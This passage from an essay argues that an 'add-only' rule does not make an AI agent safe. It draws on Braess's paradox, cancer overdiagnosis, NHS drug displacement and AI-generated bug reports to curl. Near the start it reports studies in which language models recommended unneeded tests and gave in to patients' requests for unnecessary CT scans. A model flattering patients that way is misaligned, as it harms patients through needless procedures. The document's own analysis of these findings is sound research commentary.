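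In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave written cases to five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and to ten physicians. For each case they asked whether the patient could manage at home, whether the patient needed to be seen in person, and whether a test, scan or referral was necessary. They counted an answer as correct if at least two of three physicians had chosen it, a standard that favours physicians. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did.

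Rewording a case often widened the gap. GPT-4o agreed with the standard in 91.7% of the original cases, slightly more than individual physicians (90.5%), but its agreement fell by ten percentage points when the patient described the same symptoms in more colourful language. In cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same after the rewording, the physicians' accuracy barely changed, while that of one model, Qwen2.5, fell by 13 points.

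Patients can also push a model towards more tests. In the simulated emergency visits of *SycoEval-EM* (2026), models gave in to 44.0% of requests for unneeded CT scans, compared with 27.2% of requests for opioid painkillers. The paper suggests that models give more weight to immediate harms, such as those of opioids, than to the delayed and scattered harms of a scan, which include incidental findings.

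*The promise and peril of AI chatbots in healthcare*, an article in the University of Melbourne's magazine *Pursuit*, reports a larger effect. Three chatbots (ERNIE Bot, ChatGPT and DeepSeek) diagnosed patients more accurately than human doctors did, but recommended unnecessary tests in more than 90% of cases.

By contrast, an article in BMJ (2026) discusses a study in which chatbots tended to underestimate how serious symptoms were and gave the right advice about what to do next only 43% of the time. Some of the largest comparisons measure agreement with doctors, which does not by itself show whether the models overestimate or underestimate urgency. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, which covers 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital, the two best of seven models assigned the same urgency level as the physicians in 61.7% of cases.

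An add-only rule could increase testing even if the model has no bias for or against it. The assistant at the medical practice may propose tests but not cancel them. If it identifies a booked scan as pointless, it can only add a note saying so, and the scan goes ahead unless somebody reads the note and cancels the scan.

### When everyone responds sensibly

A defender of premise 2 could blame all this on poor responses, which better guidance might prevent. In the 2019 survey, 53.2% of the doctors knew of no guideline for their latest incidental finding, and 62.8% thought accessible guidelines would help. But an addition can also leave people worse off when they all respond sensibly. The standard example is Braess's paradox, which the mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968.

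Every morning, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End. They can go through town A or town B. Two of the four roads are narrow and get slower as traffic grows, while the other two are wide and always take 45 minutes.

| Road | Minutes when $n$ drivers use it |
|---|---|
| Start to A | $n/100$ |
| A to End | 45 |
| Start to B | 45 |
| B to End | $n/100$ |

The drivers split evenly, because if one route were faster, people would switch to it. With 2,000 on each route, the trip takes $20+45=65$ minutes.

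Now somebody adds a road from A to B that takes no time to drive, and leaves the four old roads in place. The narrow road from Start to A takes at most 40 minutes even if everybody uses it, so driving to A and then across to B is always faster than taking the 45-minute road to B. For the same reason, crossing from A to B and taking the narrow road to End is always faster than taking the 45-minute road from A to End. All 4,000 drivers therefore take both narrow roads, and the trip takes $40+0+40=80$ minutes.

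Each driver can ignore the new road, but if the others keep using it, that driver's trip takes $40+45=85$ minutes. If all of them ignored it, each trip would take 65 minutes again. Without enforcement that would not last, because the first driver to go back to the new road would get to work in about 40 minutes. Although no driver has made a mistake, the new road adds a total of 1,000 hours to their travel time every morning.

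The addition could also be information. Suppose the link between A and B has always existed but no driver knows about it, and an AI agent starts telling people. Its message is true, free and useful to each person who receives it. As long as the other drivers still split evenly, the results are as follows.

| Drivers who know | Their trip (minutes) | Everyone else's trip (minutes) | Average (minutes) |
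|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65 | 65 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 4,000 | 80 | – | 80 |

Good's theorem holds for a single driver who learns of the link while nobody else does. It fails for the drivers as a group because each person's response changes the others' travel times. Premise 2 also leaves out some of the people in the table. When 500 drivers know about the link, the other 3,500 spend an extra two and a half minutes on the road because of a message they never received and so could not ignore.

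The link's effect depends on the number of drivers. With only 2,000 drivers, the trip takes 55 minutes without the link and 40 with it, so the same link saves everyone 15 minutes. As with the extra cell in the Game of Life, inspecting the addition alone would not reveal its effect.

### Withdrawing what someone has already used

The town could close the link and restore the 65-minute trip. Premise 2 relies on this kind of remedy when people cannot ignore an addition. It works for the road because drivers choose a route again each morning, but many responses to an addition last longer than that.

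Trofimov and Novikov analyse this problem, which they call *phantom compensation*. In database research, *compensation* means an action that cancels the effect of an earlier one, as a refund cancels a payment. Suppose the supplier in their example had already bought materials when the offer was withdrawn. The withdrawal cancels the offer, but the supplier still has the materials.

Let $e$ be the offer, $x$ the supplier's reaction to it and $c$ the withdrawal. Then $c$ neutralises $e$ but not $x$, even though $e$ caused $x$. The agent's own system may have no record of $x$, in which case its log shows only the offer and the withdrawal, and nothing appears to need repair.

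Trofimov and Novikov distinguish an outsider's reaction from a mistake that stays within one system. An agent might reserve a room, send out invitations that name it, and then cancel the room. The invitations are now wrong, but the system that sent them has a record of them and can send a correction. When an outsider reacts, whether a person or another company's agent, there may be no record of what they did and no agreement requiring them to undo it.

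Under an add-only rule, an agent can correct a mistake only by adding something, and someone may act on the mistake before the correction arrives. If an AI assistant files a note that wrongly gives a patient's kidney function as normal, a doctor may rely on it to prescribe a drug. A second note can correct the record, but the patient may already have taken the drug.

Nobody can reliably undo an outsider's reaction, so control over who can see an addition, and when, has to come first. Under UK Biobank's limited flagging, for example, radiographers flagged 66 volunteers, a radiologist confirmed 18, and the other 48 flags never led to a letter. A medical practice could likewise hold the assistant's messages in a drafts folder until someone has checked them.

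This remedy has limits, because an agent that negotiates on a user's behalf cannot find out how the other side will react without sending an offer. Trofimov and Novikov compare six agent systems, none of which controls how outsiders react. An add-only rule does not either, because it restricts what an agent may do to existing records but not who sees the new ones.

### Who answers for the response

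The defender can still object that the people who responded are responsible for the harm in these cases. The assistant only filed a note. A qualified doctor read it and ordered the biopsy, so the doctor is responsible if that was a mistake. Similarly, the supplier chose to buy materials before the deal was firm. On this view, premise 2 is about what people *can* do, and it remains true when they fail to do it.

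The objection has some force, because nobody can be responsible for everything that others do with information. Graham and colleagues imagine a volunteer who learns they have a brain cyst, probably benign, mistakes it for a fatal one and sells all their possessions. A researcher who had explained the finding clearly would hardly be to blame for the sale.

But the argument for the add-only rule concludes that the harm an agent can do has a bound, and that conclusion concerns what will happen if the agent acts. Let $r$ stand for a possible response and $h(r)$ for the harm that follows from it. The expected harm of an addition $a$, compared with doing nothing, is

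$$\sum_r P(r\mid a)\,h(r)-\sum_r P(r\mid \text{no-op})\,h(r).$$

A person's response to an addition belongs in this sum if the addition makes that response more likely, even if the person chose it freely. Some impact measures estimate such delayed effects with an *inaction rollout*, which projects what would happen if the agent did nothing from a given state onward.

The overall result of many people's free choices can be quite predictable. Among the UK Biobank volunteers with a false positive and follow-up data, 12 of 144 had an invasive procedure or an operation. At that rate, an organisation that sends out 1,000 similar false alarms can expect about 80 such procedures, even though it cannot say which patients will have them and each doctor may have good reasons for the decision.

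UK Biobank did not order any of the follow-up procedures, and its volunteers had agreed to receive the letters. Gibson and colleagues still accepted responsibility, counting the procedures and the worry as consequences of their own policy. They preferred limited flagging because researchers should avoid causing needless harm to volunteers and needless work for the health service. A doctor who orders a pointless biopsy can be at fault for it, and the organisation can also be at fault for a policy that predictably leads to dozens of them.

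If we count predictable responses, we must also count the good ones, including treatment for the 16 people whose serious conditions only full review detected. An agent penalized only for bad reactions would learn to withhold true findings from patients who might want to decide for themselves. Asking people in advance what they would want to know only partly solves this problem. Of the UK Biobank volunteers who received a letter and answered the question, 37% thought that people should always be told about a possible serious problem. When the team asked 105 of them twice, a few months apart, 36 gave a different answer the second time.

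## Overdiagnosis, or harm from correct findings

Premise 3 is that a correct and useful addition leaves nobody worse off. A fair test of this premise needs findings that are true and that a careful doctor would want to have. The false alarms at UK Biobank were not correct, so they do not count against it.

Cancer screening can cause harm even when its findings are correct. *Overdiagnosis* is the correct diagnosis of a condition that would never have caused symptoms or death. Treating such a cancer can only harm the patient.

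### Neither a false alarm nor an early warning

Suppose a scan finds a tumour in a 60-year-old. Let $t_s$ be the age at which the tumour would cause symptoms if untreated, and $t_o$ the age at which the patient will die of something else. If $t_s<t_o$, the scan has brought the diagnosis forward by $t_s-60$ years, which is called the *lead time*. If $t_s>t_o$, the patient is overdiagnosed. A tumour that has stopped growing never causes symptoms, so finding it is always overdiagnosis. In a false positive there is no tumour, and further tests usually show this.

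Lead time does not help a patient if treatment at 60 works no better than treatment at 67. The scan then only adds seven years of knowing about the cancer. *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* (Waite, Brady and colleagues, 2026) defines overdiagnosis more broadly, as any true diagnosis with little or no clinical benefit, which can include such cases.

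Because the definition depends on $t_o$, the same tumour can be overdiagnosed in one person but not in another. Finding a tumour that would cause symptoms at 75 could help someone who would otherwise live to 90, but not someone who will die of heart disease at 72.

A doctor cannot tell whether a particular patient was overdiagnosed without leaving the tumour alone until the patient dies of something else. Once a surgeon has removed it, a patient who is healthy at 80 may have been saved by the operation or may never have been in danger, and the medical record looks the same in both cases. Predicting overdiagnosis is no easier. Waite and colleagues note that it is often impossible to tell whether an unexpected finding on a scan will ever cause symptoms.

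This makes "useful" in premise 3 hard to define. If a useful finding is one that turns out to help, then no overdiagnosis is useful and overdiagnosis doesn't contradict the premise. But nobody can apply that definition when deciding what an AI may file, because the assistant files its note before the outcome is known. The argument for the add-only rule therefore needs "useful" to mean worth having on the evidence available at the time. An overdiagnosis can be useful in that sense and still leave the patient worse off.

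### An invented screening programme

The numbers in this example are invented. A health service screens 100,000 people for a cancer. Among them, 5,000 have a harmless tumour and 50 have one that will kill them without early treatment. The test finds 80% of each kind and gives no false positives. Doctors cannot tell the two kinds apart, so they operate on everyone who tests positive. Surgery leaves 2% of patients with lasting damage, and early treatment saves a quarter of those with a lethal tumour.

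| | Harmless tumour | Lethal tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who have one | 5,000 | 50 | 5,050 |
| Found and treated | 4,000 | 40 | 4,040 |
| Lasting surgical damage | 80 | 0.8 | about 81 |
| Lives saved | 0 | 10 | 10 |

All 4,040 diagnoses are correct. The programme saves ten lives but leaves about 81 people with lasting damage, nearly all of whom had nothing to gain from surgery. It does more good than harm only if a lasting injury is less than about an eighth as bad as a death.

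A more sensitive test would not improve this ratio. A test that found every tumour would save 12 or 13 people and injure 101. If it also revealed thousands of smaller harmless tumours that the old test could not see, it would injure still more people without saving anyone else.

### Why survival rates rise when nobody lives longer

Health services often judge their progress against a cancer by five-year survival, the share of patients alive five years after diagnosis. Overdiagnosis makes this figure misleading.

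Without screening, only the 50 lethal tumours in the example are diagnosed. Suppose all 50 patients die within five years, so five-year survival is zero. Screening then begins, but early treatment does not help, and the same 50 people die just as soon after diagnosis. The service now has 4,050 cancer patients, including the 4,040 the test found and the ten it missed, and 4,000 of them survive. Five-year survival has risen from zero to 98.8%, although screening has saved no lives.

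Lead time raises the figure further. Someone who dies of cancer at 70 counts as a five-year survivor if a scan found the tumour at 60, but not if symptoms revealed it at 67. Screening also tends to catch slow-growing tumours, an effect called *length bias*, because a tumour that takes ten years to cause symptoms can be detected for longer than one that takes a year. Deaths per 100,000 people in the whole population are a safer measure, because diagnosing more people does not change the denominator.

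### How researchers estimate the rate

Researchers can estimate how many patients are overdiagnosed, although nobody can identify which ones. The cleanest method is a randomised trial that invites only one of two groups to screening. At first the screened group has more diagnoses, because screening finds tumours earlier. After screening stops, the control group should catch up as its tumours cause symptoms. If the groups are the same size, any excess that remains after enough years is overdiagnosis.

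The same excess can produce different percentages, depending on which cancers are the denominator. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a trial ends with 1,200 cancers in the screened group and 1,100 in the control group, and that screening found 400 of the 1,200. The excess of 100 is 8% of all cancers in the screened group but 25% of those that screening found.

If researchers stop counting diagnoses before the control group has caught up, they mistake lead time for overdiagnosis. Their estimate of overdiagnosis will be too low if people in the control group arrange their own screening, because this makes the two groups more alike.

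Where there is no trial, researchers compare regions or periods with more and less screening. They have to guess how many cancers would have been diagnosed without screening. If obesity or pollution was also causing more disease, part of the rise in diagnoses was real, and the estimate of overdiagnosis depends on how large the researchers assume that part to be.

For breast cancer, *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites published estimates of overdiagnosis from about 10% to more than 50%, depending on study design and method. For thyroid cancer, *Beyond Overdiagnosis* (Druszcz, Łapińska and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of 34% to 93% of diagnoses.

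### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea began a national cancer-screening programme in 1999. The programme did not cover the thyroid, but many clinics already had ultrasound machines and offered a thyroid scan as an extra for $30 to $50. The ASCO Post's *South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening* reports that the scans appealed both to patients, who had heard for years that finding cancer early was good, and to clinics, which earned money from the scans and the biopsies that followed. *Role of breast cancer screening in the overdiagnosis of thyroid cancer* explains that women often had the thyroid scanned during a visit for breast screening.

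Thyroid scans in South Korea were cheap and painless, and added only a picture of the neck. *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2021) reports that the age-adjusted rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses rose tenfold between 1999 and 2012, from 6.3 to 63.4 per 100,000 people.

*Association between screening and the thyroid cancer "epidemic" in South Korea* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2016) examined the medical records of 5,796 patients to find out where the new cases came from. Screening had found 15.0% of the tumours in 1999 and 56.1% in 2008. The median tumour size fell from 18 to 8 millimetres, and tumours under 20 millimetres accounted for 94.4% of the increase.

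About 62% of the increase consisted of cancers that had grown just beyond the thyroid or reached nearby lymph nodes, which doctors usually take as a warning sign. Cancers that had spread to distant organs hardly increased.

If the extra diagnoses had been saving many lives, deaths should have fallen as diagnoses climbed and risen again some time after they dropped. The national cancer registry's figures, which Jung, Park and Kang (2025) give in *Clarifying the misinterpretation of case-fatality rate as mortality in thyroid cancer studies*, show neither pattern clearly:

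| Year | New cases | Deaths | Deaths per 100,000 people, adjusted for age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 12,833 | 330 | 1.28 |
| 2012 | 44,798 | 376 | 1.06 |
| 2015 | 25,576 | 341 | 0.85 |
| 2018 | 29,070 | 372 | 0.80 |

Nearly all the patients had treatment. About two-thirds had the whole thyroid removed and need lifelong replacement hormones. The ASCO Post cites insurance claims for more than 15,000 Koreans who had surgery. Of these, 11% had hypoparathyroidism, a shortage of the hormone that controls calcium in the blood, and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord.

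In 2012, only 7.9% of new patients did not have surgery, according to Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*. If the complication rates from the insurance claims applied to those who did, roughly 4,500 of them developed hypoparathyroidism and 800 had a paralysed vocal cord. Thyroid cancer killed 376 people that year.

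### What happened when diagnoses fell

Thyroid cancer diagnoses dropped by 43% between 2012 and 2015. The public argument about overdiagnosis broke out in 2014, so it cannot have started the decline, although Oh and colleagues think it sped it up. They point to a 2010 Korean guideline that told doctors not to biopsy lumps smaller than 5 millimetres unless there were other signs of cancer. Years of scanning may also have left fewer tumours to find. Doctors diagnosed 36.5 thyroid cancers for every 100 needle biopsies in 2004, but only 25.1 in 2011.

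*Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer*, which covers 2006 to 2015, reports that surgical complications fell along with diagnoses while the death rate stayed level. In the same study, richer Koreans had less lung cancer and fewer strokes than poorer ones, as one would expect, but more thyroid cancer, more thyroid screening and more complications from surgery.

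Some later work is more favourable to screening. Oh and colleagues note that the death rate began to fall in the early 2000s, that cancers with distant spread became rarer from 2010, and that less advanced cancers did so from 2012. One would expect this order if early treatment were stopping tumours before they spread. However, deaths began to fall in 2002 among men and 2004 among women, before most of the growth in screening. Park and colleagues found that about 60% of the increase in diagnoses between 1999 and 2008 came after 2005. Screening may have helped somewhat, but it is unlikely to have started the decline.

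Kim and colleagues raised the more worrying possibility that doctors had become so wary of overdiagnosis that they were missing dangerous cancers. They followed 434,228 patients and grouped them by year of diagnosis. Among those diagnosed in 2005, thyroid cancer killed 1.94 per 1,000 a year. The rate fell to 0.76 for those diagnosed in 2013, then rose to 2.70 for those diagnosed in 2018.

Jung and colleagues replied that the rise was probably an artefact, the reverse of the survival illusion. When doctors stop diagnosing harmless tumours, the remaining patients are sicker on average, so a larger share of them die even if the number of deaths stays the same. Recent patients had also had less follow-up, and the risk of death is highest in the first year after diagnosis. The death rate in the whole population kept falling.

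Their reply seems right about most of the rise, but it does not fully address the concern. Thyroid cancer can take years to kill, so many of the people whose deaths were recorded in 2018 had been diagnosed long before. If doctors missed dangerous tumours after 2013, some of the resulting deaths would not yet appear in these figures.

Druszcz and colleagues agree that overdiagnosis is the main reason for the worldwide rise in thyroid cancer, but they argue that obesity, radiation and pollution also contribute, since larger and more advanced tumours have become more common in some countries. That may be true elsewhere, but neither obesity nor pollution can explain why diagnoses in South Korea fell by 43% in three years. Diagnoses there have not stayed at that lower level. Jung and Jung (2026), in *Epidemiological Trends, Inter-Cancer Correlations, and Incidence Projections for 61 Cancer Types*,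 report 35,440 new cases in 2023.

### AI that finds more cancers

AI systems that read medical images mostly add findings, so they test premise 3 directly. The best evidence comes from a Swedish trial of breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram (a breast X-ray). In the other group, an AI system helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas and decided whether each mammogram needed one reader or two. The system therefore removed some human checks as well as adding findings.

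AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel. False alarms did not become more common, as specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% both with and without AI support.

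Gommers and colleagues' main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which screening misses and which are found before the next round or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. This difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed, as it set out to, that AI support was not appreciably worse.

Screening with AI support found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but was followed by only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. The other 1.2 per 1,000 would apparently have stayed hidden for at least two years. Some would have turned up at a later screening or eventually caused symptoms, and some might never have done either. The trial's results so far don't show how many belong to each group.

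The trial's figures for sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, do not settle the question either. Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. The second figure comes from dividing the cancers found at screening by those found at screening or in the interval afterwards:

$$\frac{6.4}{6.4+1.55}\approx 80.5\%.$$

Now suppose that every extra cancer had been harmless, so that the AI added only overdiagnosis and interval cancers stayed at 1.76 per 1,000. Sensitivity would still have risen, to $6.4/(6.4+1.76)\approx 78.4\%$. That rise is about two-thirds of the actual improvement.

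Some evidence suggests the AI did better than that. The European panel points out that most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, which it takes as a sign of real benefit. Sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for *in-situ* ones, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and which many specialists consider most likely to be harmless. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89). But the South Korean cases are a reason not to rely too heavily on such signs, since many of the extra thyroid cancers there had already reached the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds would give better evidence, because if the AI found dangerous cancers early, the women in its group should have fewer cancers in the following years.

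Colonoscopy software comes closer to being purely additive. While a doctor guides a camera through the bowel, the software draws a box on the screen around anything that looks like a polyp, a small growth on the bowel wall. The doctor usually removes the polyp. Some polyps turn into cancer over many years, but most never do.

Soleymanjahi and colleagues (2024) pooled 44 randomised trials of software that helps doctors find polyps during colonoscopy. Doctors using it found at least one adenoma, the type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 44.7% of patients, compared with 36.7% without it. The gain was mostly in small polyps, and the trials were too short to show whether anyone avoided cancer as a result. Patients found to have more polyps also have to come back for more colonoscopies.

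In 2025, a guideline panel writing in the BMJ made a weak recommendation against routine use of polyp-detection software. It judged that any effect on cancer was likely to be small and uncertain, while the extra procedures were a definite burden. The American Gastroenterological Association considered similar evidence that year and made no recommendation either way. Neither group based its decision on the software misidentifying polyps. A separate concern is that doctors who rely on the software may lose some of their own skill.

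### When correct findings save lives

A defender of premise 3 can fairly object that thyroid screening is an extreme case. Organised mammography lowers breast cancer deaths by about 20% to 30%, according to Wang and colleagues. *Epidemiological evidences on overdiagnosis of prostate and kidney cancers in Korean* treats overdiagnosis as unavoidable in screening that saves lives. Anyone who refuses to accept any overdiagnosis would also have to give up the benefits of screening.

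The trade-off is clearest in prostate cancer screening, because researchers have followed the men for 23 years. The European Randomized Study of Screening for Prostate Cancer invited some of its roughly 162,000 men to regular blood tests for PSA, a protein whose level often rises when a tumour is present. Roobol and colleagues (2025) found that the invited men were 13% less likely to die of prostate cancer than the men who were not invited. Screening prevented one such death for every 456 men invited, and 12 more men were diagnosed for each death prevented.

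After 16 years of follow-up, screening had led to 18 extra diagnoses for each death averted. This ratio improved over time because the control group was catching up on diagnoses while the benefits of early treatment were still appearing. Early results can therefore make a screening programme look worse than it is, which is another reason not to judge the Swedish trial too soon.

These results support a weaker premise, that correct findings do more good than harm. Many people would accept 12 extra diagnoses to avert one death, especially if few of the 12 led to serious injury. But premise 3 is that *nobody* ends up worse off, and a man left incontinent by surgery after an overdiagnosis is worse off than if nobody had tested him. If the add-only rule rests on the weaker premise instead, we can no longer tell whether an action is safe just from the fact that it only adds something. Somebody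 has to weigh the good against the harm for each kind of finding, because the balance differs between them.

### Finding without treating

The defender can also reply that the surgery causes the injury, not the finding, and that a patient with a harmless tumour doesn't need surgery. Doctors can avoid unnecessary surgery through *active surveillance*, in which they leave a low-risk tumour in place, check it regularly and treat it only if it grows or changes.

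Suppose doctors in the invented programme watch all 4,040 tumours, and surgeons operate only on those that grow, which are all the lethal ones and 5% of the harmless ones. Surgeons then operate on 240 people instead of 4,040, and about five have lasting damage instead of 81. The programme still saves ten lives if waiting does not make treatment less effective, and five if waiting halves the benefit.

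The British ProtecT trial tested a version of this approach in men with prostate cancer that had not spread. It randomly assigned 1,643 men to monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. Hamdy and colleagues (2023) reported that after 15 years prostate cancer had killed between 2% and 3% of the men in each group. But the cancer had spread in 9.4% of the monitored men, about twice the share in the other groups, and about 60% of the monitored men eventually had surgery or radiotherapy.

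South Korea has moved in the same direction. Kim and colleagues found that the share of thyroid patients who had no surgery rose from 7.9% in 2012 to 14.9% in 2018. In 2018, more than half of the operations removed only part of the gland, which makes complications less likely. The researchers warn that a few apparently low-risk tumours grow quickly, so patients who choose to wait need regular checks.

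Active surveillance is close to what Good's theorem assumes, which is that a person who learns of a true finding acts on it only when acting helps. It works less well when patients or doctors cannot bear to wait. The ASCO Post reports that when a cancer centre in New York offered to watch small thyroid tumours, few patients accepted. H. Gilbert Welch, a co-author of the 2014 study that drew attention to the Korean case, was not surprised. He said "the horse is out of the barn" once a doctor has told someone they have cancer.

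For this reason, Welch also wanted doctors to leave alone most small thyroid lumps found by accident. He welcomed advice from the American College of Radiology not to investigate those under 1.5 centimetres, or under 1 centimetre in patients younger than 35. The 2010 Korean guideline worked similarly. Without a tissue sample, the pathologist has no cancer to report, and the patient never has to decide whether to leave one untreated. An assistant at a medical practice could follow the same limits, but an add-only rule does not include them. Someone has to choose the size below which the assistant does not mention a lump, knowing that a few of the tumours it leaves out will be dangerous.

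## Opportunity costs, or what additions displace

Premise 4 is that additions use up nothing that others need. Copying a file nearly meets this condition, but most additions need somebody to pay for them, carry them out or read them. The *opportunity cost* of an action is the value of the best alternative use of the money, time or attention it takes up.

Suppose the medical practice has one blood-test appointment left this week. The assistant proposes a test for one patient, the doctor agrees, and a second patient who phones an hour later has to wait until Monday. The assistant deleted nothing, and its proposal may have been good, but the second patient would have had the appointment if the assistant hadn't proposed the test.

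### Displacement and missed chances

The term "opportunity cost" covers both displacement and missed chances. An addition causes *displacement* when it takes money, time or attention that someone else could have used better, as with the blood test. It is a *missed chance* when the AI itself could have done something better. If the assistant spends a night tidying the headings in old notes when it could have checked every patient's prescriptions for dangerous combinations, the tidying has a high opportunity cost even if nobody else wanted the assistant's time.

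Comparing each case with doing nothing shows the difference. If the assistant had done nothing, the second patient would have had the blood test on time. If it had done nothing instead of tidying, the prescriptions would have gone unchecked anyway. Write $w_i(a)$ for how well person $i$ fares if the assistant does $a$. Displacement makes somebody worse off than under the no-op:

$$w_i(a)<w_i(\text{no-op}) \quad\text{for at least one person } i.$$

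A missed chance requires only that some other available action $a^*$ would have done more good in total:

$$\sum_i w_i(a^*)>\sum_i w_i(a).$$

This can hold even when $a$ leaves everyone better off than the no-op does. Premise 4 is about what others need, so only displacement counts against it.

An hour the assistant spends tidying may or may not displace other work. If the practice pays for a fixed amount of computing each day and a nurse needs some of what the tidying uses, the tidying displaces the nurse's request.

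### New drugs in England

Health economists have studied displacement closely, because a health service with a fixed budget must give something up whenever it buys something new. They measure health in *quality-adjusted life years*, or QALYs. One QALY is a year in full health, and a year at half of full health counts as 0.5, so a drug that gives a patient four more years at that level adds two QALYs.

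In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which new drugs to fund. A recommendation adds a treatment without removing any other. *Population-health impact of new drugs* (Naci, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) estimated how such additions affected population health between 2000 and 2020. About 19.8 million patients received the 183 drugs it covered. The drugs added 3.75 million quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) and cost the NHS an extra £75.1 billion. The same money could have produced 5.00 million QALYs if spent on existing NHS services, so the net effect was a loss of about 1.25 million QALYs.

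The calculation has a simple form that also works for time and attention. Let $b$ be the benefit of an addition, $r$ the amount of a scarce resource it uses, and $\lambda$ the benefit that each unit of the resource would have produced in the use it was taken from. Then

$$\text{net effect}=b-\lambda r.$$

Premise 4 amounts to the claim that $\lambda r$ is close to zero. Naci and colleagues assumed that the NHS produces one QALY for every £15,000 it spends on existing services, so for the new drugs $\lambda r$ is £75.1 billion divided by £15,000, or about 5 million QALYs.

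The balance varied widely between drugs. Across appraisals, the median effect per patient treated was a net gain of 0.97 QALYs for drugs against infections and a net loss of 0.52 for cancer drugs. In 2010, NICE recommended trastuzumab for advanced stomach cancer at a cost of £43,206 per QALY, so other patients lost 2.88 QALYs for every one the drug provided.

The 5.00 million lost QALYs were estimated, not observed. The £15,000 figure, which the UK health department also uses, comes from research on how health outcomes change with NHS spending. The best-known study behind it compared parts of England that received different amounts of money. Critics point out that this research relies on death rates in some areas of medicine and on assumptions about quality of life and all the other areas.

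The result depends heavily on the assumed cost of a QALY from existing services. The new drugs cost about £20,000 per QALY on average (£75.1 billion divided by 3.75 million), so they displaced more health than they created only if existing services produce a QALY for less than that. Assuming £30,000 instead of £15,000 turns the loss of 1.25 million QALYs into a gain of about the same size. NICE's limit in those years was £20,000 to £30,000, but Naci and colleagues argue that this range never had any empirical basis.

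Drug companies dispute the picture too. The British industry's trade association, the ABPI, stresses in its reply, *Is investing in medicines harming the health of the UK population?*, that companies pay back what the NHS spends on branded medicines above an agreed rate of growth. Naci and colleagues left these rebates out because they were fairly low in the period. Rebates would have had to return about £19 billion, a quarter of the extra cost, to bring the net effect up to zero. The industry can also say that drugs become cheap once their patents expire. Only 35 of the 183 had cheaper copies by 2020, and the result stayed negative even when the researchers assumed a 90% price cut for those. But the study ends in 2020, so it leaves out the cheap treatment that the other drugs will provide later.

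So it is uncertain whether the new drugs did more good than harm, but it is much clearer that they displaced something. Even at £30,000 per QALY, the most favourable of these figures, the NHS gave up 2.5 million QALYs to pay for them.

### Twenty-seven hours in a working day

Doctors have limited hours in a day, and medical guidelines add to what they should do in that time. *Is 'too much medicine' a guideline-driven phenomenon?*, an article by a working group on patients with several illnesses, cites a simulation that applied US guidelines for preventive, chronic and acute care to 2,500 adults representative of the population. A primary-care doctor would need up to 27 hours per working day to follow them all. Porter and colleagues, who published the simulation in 2022, estimated that preventive care alone would take 14.1 hours. *Family Physicians as Team Leaders* had estimated a total of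 21.7 hours in 2009.

The simulation included only preventive services that an expert panel had graded A or B, meaning the panel was reasonably confident that they do more good than harm. Each service, taken alone, is the kind of addition that premise 3 describes. Because doctors can't work 27 hours a day, they leave some of these services out. According to *Assessment of Physician Priorities in Delivery of Preventive Care*, only 8% of US adults receive every service recommended for them.

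Good advice can displace better advice. In an invented example, a doctor has ten minutes left with a patient who smokes. Talking about smoking would take all ten and add 0.05 QALYs on average. The assistant puts five correct reminders on the screen, each of which takes two minutes and adds 0.002 QALYs. If the doctor works through the reminders, the patient gains 0.01 QALYs instead of 0.05.

The reminders can do harm because doctors who rank their tasks imperfectly may not skip them. Ranking also takes time, and a reminder on the screen is harder to skip than a conversation nobody has prompted. The working group therefore wants guideline writers to consider the "time needed to treat" as well as the benefit.

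More staff can ease the shortage. Porter and colleagues estimated that the doctor's share of the work would fall to 9.3 hours a day if nurses, pharmacists and others took on much of it. The health service would then have to pay those staff with money it could have spent on something else.

### Reports to the curl project

Language models can write a plausible report in minutes, but a person may need hours to check it. The curl project has dealt with this imbalance for longer than most. curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has about thirty billion installations. Anybody can report a suspected security flaw. A team of seven maintainers assesses the reports, according to Help Net Security's *Behind the scenes of cURL with its founder*. From 2019, the project paid a bounty for genuine flaws.

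In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg wrote that about 20% of that year's submissions were "AI slop" and that only about 5% were genuine vulnerabilities. During one week in December 2025, the curl team received twelve reports through its reporting platform, HackerOne, and confirmed none of them. Stenberg told the project's followers that he seemed to have done nothing else that week. The bounty ended on 31 January 2026, which Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) describes as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting".

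The false reports did nearly disappear, but the workload went up.

| Period | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| January to early July 2025 | About two a week | About 5% |
| One week in December 2025 | 12 through HackerOne | None |
| March and April 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| November 2026, from a single AI scan | 45 | 5 (11%) |

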